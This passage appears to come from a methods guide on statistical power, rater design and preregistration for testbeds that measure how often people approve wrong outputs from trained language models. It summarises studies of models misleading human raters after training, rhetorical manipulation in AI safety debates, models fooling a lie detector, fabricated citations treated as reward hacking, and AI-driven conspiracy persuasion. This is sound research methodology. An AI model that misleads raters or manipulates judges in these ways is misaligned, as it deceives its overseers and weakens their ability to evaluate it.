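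Repeated verdicts also reduce the number of outputs that researchers can test. With 300 verdicts, they can have three people judge each of 100 outputs or one person judge each of 300. Steen and Markert found that, for comparing systems, one judgement per summary gave more statistical power than several judgements of fewer summaries. Results from the single-judgement design also matched those of the full study at least as well, and usually better. Researchers building a testbed can collect one verdict per output and have several people judge a small additional set to measure agreement.

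One complication is that in Steen and Markert's study the same person rated every system's summary of an article. In a testbed, raters should not see the same question twice. A practical solution is to put raters in pairs and give each pair its own 20 questions that both models got wrong:

| | Questions 1–10 | Questions 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | Model A | Model B |
| Second rater | Model B | Model A |

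Each output gets one verdict, and no rater sees a question twice. Researchers calculate the difference between the models for each pair. Each rater's leniency and each question's difficulty affect both models equally, so they cancel out. The pairs share no raters or questions, and if they share no passages either, their results are independent. A simple t-test across the pairs then supports conclusions about new raters and new questions together. Researchers can mix in correct outputs so that raters do not learn to reject everything, but the verdicts on those outputs belong in a separate comparison.

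## How many raters, items and training runs are needed

How many pairs of raters a study needs depends mainly on how small a difference it has to detect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. A difference usually counts as detected if the result is significant at the 5% level. Studies usually aim for 80% power, which means a one in five chance of missing a real difference of the stated size.

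Before researchers can calculate how many raters, items and training runs they need, they have to choose the size of the difference the study should detect. This should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which training procedure a developer adopts. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of tasks. If one more approved error per 100 outputs would change the decision, the study has to detect a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. The required rise is 12.5 points if it would take five more approved errors to change the decision.

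### The formula for two rates

For two false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of wrong outputs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect a difference in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, so the squared term is 7.85.

Wen and colleagues found a rise from 41% to 65% with the task-specific reward. To detect a difference that large, each arm needs 7.85 × (0.242 + 0.228) / 0.24², or about 64 judgements. To detect a difference between 45% and 55%, each arm needs about 388.

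| False positive rates | Judgements per arm, 80% power | Judgements per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 41% and 65% | 64 | 86 |
| 45% and 55% | 388 | 520 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 1,566 | 2,096 |
| 5% and 15% | 137 | 184 |

Halving the difference a study is designed to detect roughly quadruples the sample required. Detecting the same difference in percentage points takes fewer judgements when the rates are close to zero, because verdicts vary less when raters give nearly every item the same one.

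### Why small studies exaggerate

Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions per comparison that both models got wrong. With 100 judgements per arm, a study has 80% power only to detect differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

Suppose the true rates are 45% and 55%, a difference of 10 points. A study of this size then has 30% power, and its result is significant only if the measured difference is at least 14 points. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true difference, and these results average about 18 points. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published differences will average nearly twice the true one.

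Wen and colleagues reported rises of 18 to 24 points, which is the range where this problem could occur. But all three comparisons showed a large rise. If the true rise were 10 points each time and the comparisons were independent, all three would be significant in only about 3% of such studies. The true rise is therefore unlikely to be that small, although a replication should still plan for less than 24 points. Planning for a 12-point rise, say from 47% to 59%, takes about 268 judgements per arm, compared with 64 for a 24-point rise.

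In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined published experiments in language processing and concluded that many were underpowered. Under their assumptions, the most common design for a human rating study could not reliably detect small differences between models.

### Several judgements from the same rater

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but a lenient rater who judges 20 outputs adds 20 lenient verdicts to one arm. If each rater judges only one arm, the standard correction is to multiply the sample by

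1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wrong outputs each rater judges, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between raters.

With 20 judgements per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. This raises the number of judgements needed per arm from 388 to about 757, which requires 38 raters. If 40% of outputs are wrong and raters see them in that proportion, they have to make about 1,890 judgements per arm for 757 to be of wrong outputs. At three minutes each, that takes about 95 hours per arm.

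Spreading the work over more raters reduces the total number of judgments needed. If each rater judges eight wrong outputs, the factor falls to 1.35, and 66 raters per arm need to judge about 1,310 outputs. But researchers then have to recruit, instruct and screen 28 more people per arm.

If there are too few raters, the study can't reach the target however many outputs each one judges, because k raters provide the equivalent of at most k/ρ independent judgements. With a ρ of 0.05, 15 raters per arm provide the equivalent of at most 300, which is fewer than the 388 needed.

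### When each rater judges both arms

This correction is too large if every rater judges both models equally often, because most of a rater's leniency then cancels out. The factor becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr

In this version, m is the number of wrong outputs that each rater judges in each arm, and r is the correlation between raters' leniency towards one model and their leniency towards the other. If r is 1, raters differ only in general leniency, and the factor falls slightly below 1. If r is 0, differences in leniency don't cancel between the arms, and the formula is the same as before.

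| Design, with ρ = 0.05 | Factor | Judgements per arm | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm per rater, 20 judgements | 1.95 | 757 | 76 |
| Both arms, 10 judgements in each, r = 0 | 1.45 | 563 | 57 |
| Both arms, 10 judgements in each, r = 0.6 | 1.15 | 447 | 45 |
| Both arms, 10 judgements in each, r = 1 | 0.95 | 369 | 37 |

Each rater does the same amount of work in all four designs. In the third row, having each rater judge both arms reduces the number of raters needed by about 40%. Researchers who applied the factor of 1.95 to that design would collect far more verdicts than they need, while those who ignored clustering would collect somewhat too few. Researchers can estimate r only by running a pilot study in which raters judge both models.

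None of these factors allows for variation between questions, so conclusions about new questions need a larger sample.

### Simulating a crossed design

When both raters and questions vary, simulation is usually easier than a formula. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually complete example. The study compared how well people and the language model Llama 3.3 could fool an automated lie detector. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite a true statement so that the detector would classify it as false, or a false statement so that it would be classified as true. The main prediction was that the difference between people and the model would depend on which way the statement was being rewritten.

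To choose the sample size, the researchers worked through these steps:

1. They ran a pilot with 386 attack sequences, each consisting of one statement and all the attempts to rewrite it. They fitted a mixed-effects model with terms for the statement and its topic.
2. They treated the pilot's estimates as the truth and generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each possible sample size, drawing the statement and topic effects from bell curves.
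3. They tested the main prediction in every dataset and counted how often the result was significant. Power was 76% with 304 sequences, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608.
4. They repeated this with 262 statements and between 13 and 17 topics, instead of copying the pilot's materials exactly. Power was 96% with 524 sequences.
5. They set the effect to zero and confirmed that about 5% of the datasets still gave a significant result, as they should.
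6. They reduced the effect to 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot estimate, in case the pilot had exaggerated it. With the pilot's statements and topics, 608 sequences were enough at 75%, and 1,216 at 50%. No sample size they tried was enough at 25%.

Pfründer and colleagues aimed for 650 sequences, expecting to exclude about 10%, and collected 660. They excluded 24%, mostly because of failed attention checks or rewrites that were too short or changed the meaning, which left 501. At a 24% exclusion rate, a study must collect 770 sequences to end with 585 usable ones, compared with 650 at a 10% rate.

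They also calculated power at the 5% level but reported tests at the 1% level, which lowers 95% power to about 85%. Neither change mattered, because the effect was very large. People made 52.2% of true statements look false, compared with 4.2% for Llama 3.3. People made 52.7% of false statements look true, compared with 90.6% for Llama 3.3. The estimate for the main prediction was 13 times its standard error, whereas 95% power at the 5% level requires an expected ratio of 3.6.

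A testbed can follow the same steps, but its statistical model needs more terms. Each person in this experiment supplied one sequence, so the model needed no rater term, and the outcome was the detector's confidence, not a human verdict. For a testbed, researchers can draw random values for the rater and question terms of the logistic model from the previous section, calculate the probability that a given rater approves a given output, and draw the verdict at random with that probability. The simulation should also use the planned assignment of outputs to raters, the exclusions and the final analysis.

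A rough formula helps to check the result:

variance of the difference = s_b²/R + s_d²/Q + 2s²/V

R is the number of raters, Q the number of questions that both models got wrong, and V the number of verdicts per arm. The standard deviation s_b measures how much the difference between the procedures varies from rater to rater, s_d measures how much it varies from question to question, and s measures the leftover noise in one verdict. The table assumes that s_b is 10 percentage points, s_d is 30, s is 45, and the true difference is 10.

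| Raters | Questions | Verdicts per arm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 400 | 58% |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 60% |
| 40 | 200 | 400 | 68% |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 74% |
| 40 | 100 | 800 | 69% |
| 80 | 200 | 800 | 86% |

The simple formula gave 80% power with 388 judgements per arm, but here 400 give only 58%, mainly because the questions vary. Doubling the number of raters hardly helps. Using 400 questions instead of 100, with one verdict per output, raises power more than collecting twice as many verdicts on the original questions does. But usable questions are hard to find. If both models are wrong on 20% of a benchmark, it must contain 2,000 questions to yield 400 usable ones.

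### Power for one test is not power for another

Recchia and colleagues calculated that the 192 participants in their first experiment gave them 85% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The calculation covered only the test of whether people who had questioned the model were more accurate than the model alone. With four questions per person, 0.2 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points of accuracy.

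The same 192 people gave much less power for comparing participants who had read arguments for both answers with those who had not. Each group had 96 people, and both groups' averages were uncertain, whereas the model's accuracy was a fixed number. This comparison had only about 28% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so the lack of a significant overall benefit is weak evidence that reading both arguments does not help.

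Their second experiment had fewer people but many more answers from each, with 106 participants and 48 questions. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, a comparison of two equal groups had 80% power to detect a difference of about 9 points in the first experiment and about 4 points in the second. The second was the more sensitive test of its intervention, despite having just over half as many participants. Both figures ignore variation between questions.

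### What 369 judges and four stories can show

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks change how people judge a debate between two AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters presented favourable facts, argued their case and then replied to each other. The judges read only the debate.

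Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style:

- anchoring, which organizes the argument around facts that the debater stated at the beginning;
- verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail to the same argument;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon, which uses legal or technical language to sound more authoritative.

The researchers applied each style to each side in two versions, which gave 68 dialogues across four stories. They kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it.

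Four hundred people recruited through Prolific judged one dialogue each. The researchers excluded 29 for reading faster than 400 words per minute and two for failing a question about the story, which left 369.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

Judges chose side A 17.2 percentage points more often when side A was manipulated than when side B was. Half of this difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

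The plain debates fit this summary poorly. If manipulation helped both sides equally, the figure for the plain debates should lie about halfway between the figures for the two manipulated conditions, but it is higher than both. Compared with the plain debates, judges shifted 21 points towards B when side B used manipulation, but 4 points away from A when side A used it. This may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged the plain debates, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that manipulation helped side A.

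No single style had a significant effect:

| Style | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

These four non-significant results are not evidence that the individual styles are harmless, because each estimate has a standard error of nearly 6 points. If every style really shifted judgements by 8.6 points, each test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. All four would be non-significant about one time in five, and about half the time after the correction for multiple tests that Liu and colleagues used. They would have needed about 250 judges per style to have 80% power for each style separately.

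The number of stories is a more serious limit, and adding judges would not remove it. Liu and colleagues treated the 369 choices as independent, with no term for the story or the dialogue. But accuracy varied greatly between stories. Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed, 72% were right about a missing quarterback but only 29% about a missing briefcase.

These differences in difficulty do not by themselves bias the 8.6-point result, because the researchers manipulated both sides equally often in every story. The uncertainty comes from how much the effect of manipulation varies between stories. If the shifts in the four stories were 2, 6, 10 and 16 points, they would average 8.5 points and all be in the same direction, but a t-test across the stories would give *p* = 0.065. Even if manipulation had no effect, all four shifts would be in the same direction by chance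 one time in eight.

Another result from the experiment shows how misleading a small number of stories can be. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (*p* < 0.001). Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could also be due to how hard the stories were. A t-test across stories, using the accuracy of the judges who explained their choices, gives *p* = 0.13.

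The experiment therefore suggests that other people reading these debates would probably also move towards the manipulated side. It gives much weaker evidence about debates on other stories, let alone scientific questions. The effect is probably larger than it would be for ordinary attempts at manipulation, because the researchers selected dialogues that had already swayed an AI judge. They also instructed the debaters to use these styles, so the results do not show whether training would produce them.

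### Training runs are a sample too

The random seed for a training run determines, for example, the order of the training examples and which outputs the model tries during reinforcement learning. Two runs of the same procedure with different seeds therefore produce different models, and one may mislead people more than the other. ICLR Blogposts reported an extreme case in which the trained model answered almost everything with A in some runs and B in others.

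If a study trains one model with each procedure, any difference between the models may come from the procedures or from chance variation between training runs. Suppose two procedures produce equally misleading models on average, but the false positive rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if raters measure both models perfectly.

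Adding raters to a study of two models makes researchers more likely to mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the training procedures. With 200 independent verdicts per arm, about 26% of such studies would report a significant difference. That share rises to about 51% with 800 verdicts per arm and about 73% with 3,200. These differences could be real without being caused by the procedures.

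Researchers can address this by training several models with each procedure and comparing the averages. Under the same assumptions, and if each model is measured precisely, five runs per procedure give almost 80% power to detect a true difference of 10 points, and three runs give a little under 50%. Researchers can calculate the false positive rate for each run and compare the two procedures' rates with a t-test, or they can add a term for the run to the mixed-effects model.

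Adding training runs doesn't require more verdicts. With 400 verdicts per arm on a single model, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Spreading those verdicts over five models per arm, with 80 on each, reduces it to less than 5. The extra runs do add training time. At about three days per run, as in ICLR Blogposts' experiments, ten runs would take a month on the same equipment.

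A cheaper first step is to train several models with different seeds and compare their accuracy and reward, which requires no raters. If these vary widely, a single run is not enough. Even if they hardly vary, the false positive rate may still vary, because two equally accurate models can argue differently. Researchers who can afford only one run per procedure should limit their conclusions to the two models they tested.

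Using different tasks and starting models also gives some protection against an unlucky training run. Wen and colleagues made three comparisons, each with a different trained model, and raters accepted more wrong outputs from all three. One unlucky run could not produce that pattern, though a fault in shared training code could.

### How one additional model changed a result

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the sample of models. The study measured how often language models invent sources, comparing base models, which have only been pre-trained, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further. An AI judge with web access, rather than a panel of raters, decided whether doubtful citations were real.

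The registered plan called for 23 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, but the first analysis had only 12. Naboulsi later added three more and recalculated the power of a test of whether further training increases fabrication most for obscure sources:

| Checkpoints | Power at the 5% level | Power at the strictest corrected level |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (planned) | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| 12 | 73.0% | 54.0% |
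| 15 | 83.0% | 69.0% |

The result was not significant with either 12 or 15 checkpoints. Naboulsi rightly treated the first result as inconclusive, because the study could easily have missed an effect of the expected size.

Another result changed substantially. With 12 checkpoints, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated source from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the base models. This apparent fall rested on about 2,700 answers per type of prompt, but on only three base models. The fourth behaved quite differently:

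| Base model | Fabrication, neutral prompt | Fabrication, citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Including Qwen2.5-72B shrank the average fall among base models from 8.3 points to 1.8. The rise among further-trained models stayed at about 40 points, so that part of the finding is more secure.

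The confidence intervals gave little indication of this change. With 12 checkpoints, the study estimated that the request's effect on the odds of fabrication was 102 times as large in further-trained models as in base models (95% interval 49 to 211). With 15, the estimate was 6.75. The main statistical model allowed some models to fabricate more than others but assumed that all base models responded to the request in the same way, so its interval described uncertainty about these models much better than uncertainty about new ones. Odds ratios also become very large when one rate is close to zero. In percentage points, the estimate fell only from 47.8 to 41.5.

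The 12 checkpoints came from three series, each with a base model and three successive versions built from it, and two of the series used the same training recipe, so they were not 12 independent training runs. Checkpoints that a testbed takes from a single run are not independent either, because they share the chance events from earlier in that run.

### How to show that two procedures do not differ

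To claim that two training procedures produce equally misleading models, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, ideally the smallest difference worth detecting, and then test whether the true difference is smaller than that margin in both directions. A non-significant result from a standard test of difference is not enough, because a very small study would produce one almost every time.

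The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. For a margin of 10 points, the first tests whether the difference is below +10 and the second whether it is above −10, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. The examples assume false positive rates near 50% and independent judgements.

| Judgements per arm | Measured difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
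|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | −9.6 to 13.6 | No | No |
| 800 | 2 points | −2.1 to 6.1 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 1.4 to 6.6 | Yes | Yes |

The study with 100 judgements per arm is inconclusive, although it measured the same difference as the study in the second row. The largest study finds a real difference that is too small to matter by its own standard.

If the procedures are truly equal, showing equivalence within 10 points with 80% power requires about 428 judgements per arm, slightly more than the 388 needed to detect a 10-point difference. A 5-point margin requires about 1,713. Clustering and variation between training runs increase these numbers too.

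Published claims of "no difference" often fail this test. Pfründer and colleagues concluded that people and Llama 3.3 did not differ in how many attempts they needed to make true statements look false. People needed 22% more attempts on average (*p* = 0.061), with a 90% interval of about 3% to 45% more. The data are compatible with a considerable difference and fit equal performance rather poorly.

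Liu and colleagues tested for differences between the four rhetorical styles and got *p* = 0.956, which they called inconclusive rather than evidence that the styles are equally effective. The largest gap, between verbosity and fallacies, was 4 points, with a 90% interval from about −9 to +17, so verbosity could be much more persuasive than fallacies or somewhat less.

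## Fixing the analysis in advance

A test at the 5% level and any power calculation based on it assume that the researchers chose the test before seeing the data. A deception testbed gives them many chances to choose afterwards. They can report the false positive rate on questions that both models got wrong, the false positive rate on all errors, or the approved-error rate. They can count "unsure" as a rejection or as half an approval. They can also keep or drop raters who answered quickly and outputs with disputed gold labels. These four choices alone allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses of the same verdicts.

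Researchers can exploit this freedom without meaning to. If their first analysis shows no difference between two training procedures, they may naturally wonder whether careless raters hid a real difference, remove those raters and rerun the analysis. They would probably not have done this if the first analysis had shown the difference they expected.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper. The researchers can still run analyses they chose after seeing the results, but readers can tell that those weren't in the plan.

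### How extra tests produce false findings

If two procedures do not differ, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result one time in 20. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Different analyses of the same verdicts are not independent, so 24 of them carry less risk of a false positive than 24 separate studies would, but the risk is still above 5%. Naboulsi describes a small example from the study of invented citations. An early draft treated the stage of training either as a scale or as a set of categories, and reported whichever version was significant. Naboulsi puts the resulting error rate at roughly 9.75%, the figure for two independent tests, but the true rate was probably lower because both versions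 used the same data. The final paper required both versions to be significant. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, but it makes real effects harder to detect. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both detect a real effect only 64% of the time.

Deciding when to stop based on the results also makes false findings more likely. Suppose researchers test for a difference after every 80 verdicts per arm and stop as soon as it is significant or they reach 400. With five tests, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. They can bring it back to 5% by fixing the number of tests beforehand and requiring a *p*-value below about 0.016 at each one.

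When a study has several hypotheses, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk of any false positive and detects more real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Suppose three tests give *p*-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

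Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Naboulsi applied Holm's method separately to two experiments, each with five tests listed in advance. If researchers draw up the list after seeing the results, they can weaken the correction by leaving out tests that weren't significant.

### What the plan has to settle

A plan for a testbed needs rules precise enough that two people could apply them to the same data and get the same answer.

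| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Difference in the false positive rate on questions that both models got wrong, counting "unsure" as not approving |
| Unit of analysis | One rater's verdict on one output |
| Model and fallback | Mixed-effects logistic model with all four random effects; if it does not converge, a t-test across pairs of raters |
| Exclusions | Remove raters who fail two of three checks, before they see either model's outputs |
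| Stopping rule | Stop at 400 verdicts on wrong outputs per arm, with no tests before then |
| Multiple tests | One primary test, uncorrected; Holm's method for the four secondary tests |
| Model checkpoints | The last checkpoint of each of five training runs per procedure |

The unit of analysis can change a result considerably. Naboulsi counted whole responses instead of individual citations, and treated responses without citations as containing no fabrication. Only 5.3% of responses from one base model, OLMo-2-13B, contained any citation, so its low fabrication rate mostly reflects how rarely it cited anything. A rate per citation would have measured how often the citations it did give were fabricated.

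Training usually produces several saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, and researchers should choose which to use before raters see any outputs. Suppose they show raters five checkpoints that are equally misleading, collect 100 judgements of wrong outputs for each, and report the checkpoint with the highest false positive rate. That rate will be about 6 percentage points too high on average. Researchers introduce a similar bias if they read the outputs themselves, before any rater does, and pick the checkpoint with the most persuasive errors. A rule such as "the last checkpoint" or "the checkpoint with the highest reward" avoids both problems.

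The plan should also identify the exact version of each model. Naboulsi recorded a permanent identifier for every checkpoint and published a hash of the question set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Researchers have less control over the version of a commercial model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could talk people into or out of conspiracy theories. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during one of the paper's experiments, so the results for that model mix two versions. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating all of a testbed's outputs before they recruit raters.

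### When the planned model does not work

Recchia and colleagues registered their analyses, but the statistical models were too complex for the data. In their first experiment, the planned models included participants' numeracy and reasoning scores, the question's topic, and random effects for participants and questions. The model of accuracy failed to converge. The model of the probability participants assigned to the correct answer produced a "singular fit", which usually means that the data are not informative enough to estimate all of the model's random effects.

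Recchia and colleagues therefore reported simpler models beside the planned ones. These left out the participant and question effects, which can make false findings much more common but probably did little harm here. Where both versions worked, they led to the same conclusions. For example, participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong (*p* = 0.02 in the simple model and 0.03 in the full one). Only the simple model was available for accuracy. In that model, accuracy clearly improved after people had talked to the AI (*p* < 0.001), even though ignoring the link between the same person's answers before and after usually makes such a test less sensitive.

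A testbed should have a safer fallback, because it mainly compares two models' outputs and raters may react differently to them. The t-test across independent pairs of raters would work, since it cannot fail to converge. As another precaution, Naboulsi registered both a simple and a complex model, with a rule for choosing which model's *p*-value to report.

### Exclusions after raters have seen the outputs

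A registered exclusion rule that researchers apply equally to both arms can still create a false difference between them if the outputs affect who is excluded.

Suppose two models are equally misleading. Each model is assigned a separate group of 200 raters, and each rater judges one wrong output. In both groups, 30% of the 140 careful raters and 90% of the 60 careless raters accept the output they see. Afterwards, everyone answers a question about what they read. The first model writes longer outputs, so more of its careless raters get the question wrong.

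| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters excluded | 40 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| False positive rate, all raters | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate, after exclusions | 38% | 46% |

The second model now appears 8 points more misleading, only because more of its careless raters stayed in the study.

Checks that raters complete before they see any output cannot cause this bias. Costello and colleagues did most of their screening at that stage. To find people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, they kept only those whose confidence in it was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then randomly assigned these people to an AI that argued for or against the theory, and reported that dropout after assignment was similar in the two conditions.

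If a check has to come later, researchers can report how many raters it removed from each arm and how much those raters could have changed the result. Liu and colleagues, who studied rhetorical tricks in debates, planned to have 160 people judge debates that manipulated side A and another 160 judge debates that manipulated side B. If they recruited as many people as planned, the exclusions removed 12 people from the first group and 11 from the second. The remaining judges chose side A about 17 percentage points more often when it was the manipulated side. If the excluded people had chosen at random, including them would reduce this difference to about 16 points. If they had all chosen against the manipulated side, the difference would fall to 9 points and no longer be statistically significant. This is very unlikely, so the exclusions probably did not create the effect.

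Excluding outputs can cause the same problem as excluding raters. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate information. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it failed to do so in 14.8% of conversations, often arguing against the theory instead. Across all conversations, people's belief rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the conversations in which the AI did not comply would raise this to about 8 points, but that figure would measure how persuasive the AI is when it follows the instructions, rather than the effect of giving it those instructions.

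If one training procedure teaches a model to admit that it does not know, dropping those admissions would leave a benefit of the procedure out of the comparison. The main analysis should keep them, and a secondary analysis can cover only the questions that both models tried to answer.

Naboulsi's plan excluded responses whose only citations could not be verified. Because the training might affect how many such responses a model produced, the plan also required an analysis that kept them and counted the unverifiable citations as fabricated. The main analysis included 42,845 of the 43,200 responses, so the exclusion removed fewer than 1% overall.

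### Which departures from a plan matter

Published studies often depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons. A departure is harmless if it could not have affected the difference between the arms, or if the conclusion is the same with and without it. A departure is more worrying if the researchers had already seen results that it could improve.

Liu and colleagues listed five kinds of change in an appendix to their debate study. Most of them should not affect the main comparison:

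- They halved the bonus for a correct verdict from $1 to $0.50 to save money. Judges may have made less effort, but the change applied to everyone.
- They released the study in four stages instead of two, to check data quality more often. This would matter if they had been free to stop once the result was significant, but they collected all 400 planned submissions.
- They reported effects in percentage points instead of odds ratios. They listed this as a change to the statistical model, but it affected how they expressed the effect and its uncertainty, not the test of whether manipulation had one.

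The change in exclusions was more serious. The registered plan excluded people who failed a "comprehension check" or an "attention check" but did not define either. The comprehension check became an entry requirement, which could not favour one side because people took it before they were assigned a debate. But Liu and colleagues also added a limit on reading speed, which was not in the plan and caused nearly all the exclusions. Their list of changes does not show when they chose this limit. Registering it in advance would have ruled out the possibility that they chose it after seeing the verdicts, when they could have compared several limits.

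Liu and colleagues also changed their hypotheses. They split the second into two questions, whether each rhetorical style had an effect and whether the effects differed in size. Neither gave a significant result, so the split did not produce a new positive finding. They dropped the third hypothesis, that human and AI judges would differ, although they had collected the data to test it. They explained that the comparison was less central, partly because the AI judges used to select the debates had given results in the same direction as the human judges. That is a weak reason for leaving out a registered test, because it depends on the results. The omission does not affect the finding that manipulation moved people's judgements, and they disclosed it and released the human responses.

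Recchia and colleagues were right to correct a mistake in their registered plan rather than follow it. The planned models used the experimental group as a fixed effect and also nested participants within it as a random effect, which made no sense statistically. The team instead treated participants and questions as separate random effects, and reported that this did not meaningfully change any result.

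They also recruited from a wider group than planned because too many people dropped out of the original one. The registration had already named the wider group as an alternative. This is good practice because planning for likely problems reduces the need to depart from the plan.

Costello and colleagues registered three of their four experiments. They filed no separate plan for the third, in which the AI could use only accurate information, so they labelled all its results exploratory. The label was cautious, because they reused the second experiment's registered design and changed only the AI's instructions, which they had written before collecting the data.

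The third experiment's main weakness is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two sets of instructions, which registration could not have fixed. Costello and colleagues compared its results with those of the second experiment, for which they had recruited a separate sample. Arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points in the second experiment and 4.6 points in the third, but the average age also differed, at 59 in the second and 48 in the third. Random assignment would have made the comparison more reliable. The age difference probably does not explain the result, because arguments against conspiracy theories worked about equally well in both experiments and age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

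Some departures from the registered analysis change the size of an effect but not its direction. Naboulsi found that one step in the registered procedure for checking citations did not work on the study's own data, and corrected it. Asking for citations raised fabrication more in further-trained models than in base models, by 47.8 percentage points with the correction and 33.5 without it. The difference between asking for citations and asking for a long answer was 28.4 points with the correction and 12.6 without it. Because Naboulsi reported both versions, readers who distrust the correction can use the smaller numbers.

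Researchers can reduce bias in decisions they did not fix in advance by hiding from themselves which arm the data came from. A colleague who is not involved in the analysis can replace the labels "before RLHF" and "after RLHF" with random codes that differ from question to question. The researchers can then settle exclusions and disputed gold labels without knowing which arm a decision would favour.

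### Recording what actually happened

A registered plan describes only what researchers intended to do, so readers also need a full account of what they did. Published evaluations often omit basic details, as Steen and Markert found when they looked at how raters were assigned.

Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz developed the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard questionnaire for recording the details of human evaluations in natural language processing. Researchers fill in one form for each experiment. It asks how they selected the outputs, how many evaluators they used, how they recruited and trained them, what the evaluators saw, which quality the evaluators judged and on what scale, how the researchers analysed the responses, and whether they preregistered the design.

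The form makes studies easier to compare and repeat. It would show, for example, that raters in one study judged whether an answer was correct, while raters in another judged whether it was convincing. Because the form covers all evaluations of generated text, researchers building a testbed should add the source and estimated error rate of the gold labels, the number of training runs, the rule for choosing checkpoints, the time limit, the payment formula, and the number of raters excluded from each arm. They can complete most of the form before the study starts, which helps them notice decisions they have not yet made.

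A completed datasheet does not show when the researchers made each decision. An exclusion rule they invented after seeing the results looks the same as one they planned in advance, so the datasheet cannot replace preregistration.

### Is registration too rigid for exploratory work?

Preregistration works best when researchers already know what to measure. In early work on a new training procedure, they may not know whether the model's errors will be persuasive because of invented quotations, tangled code or a confident tone. A strict plan could commit them to measuring the wrong thing and discourage them from following up unexpected results.

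Exploratory analysis has produced useful results in the studies discussed here. In one such analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong. Costello and colleagues noticed only afterwards that arguments against conspiracy theories were more likely than arguments for them to cause very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, and 7% did when it argued in favor.

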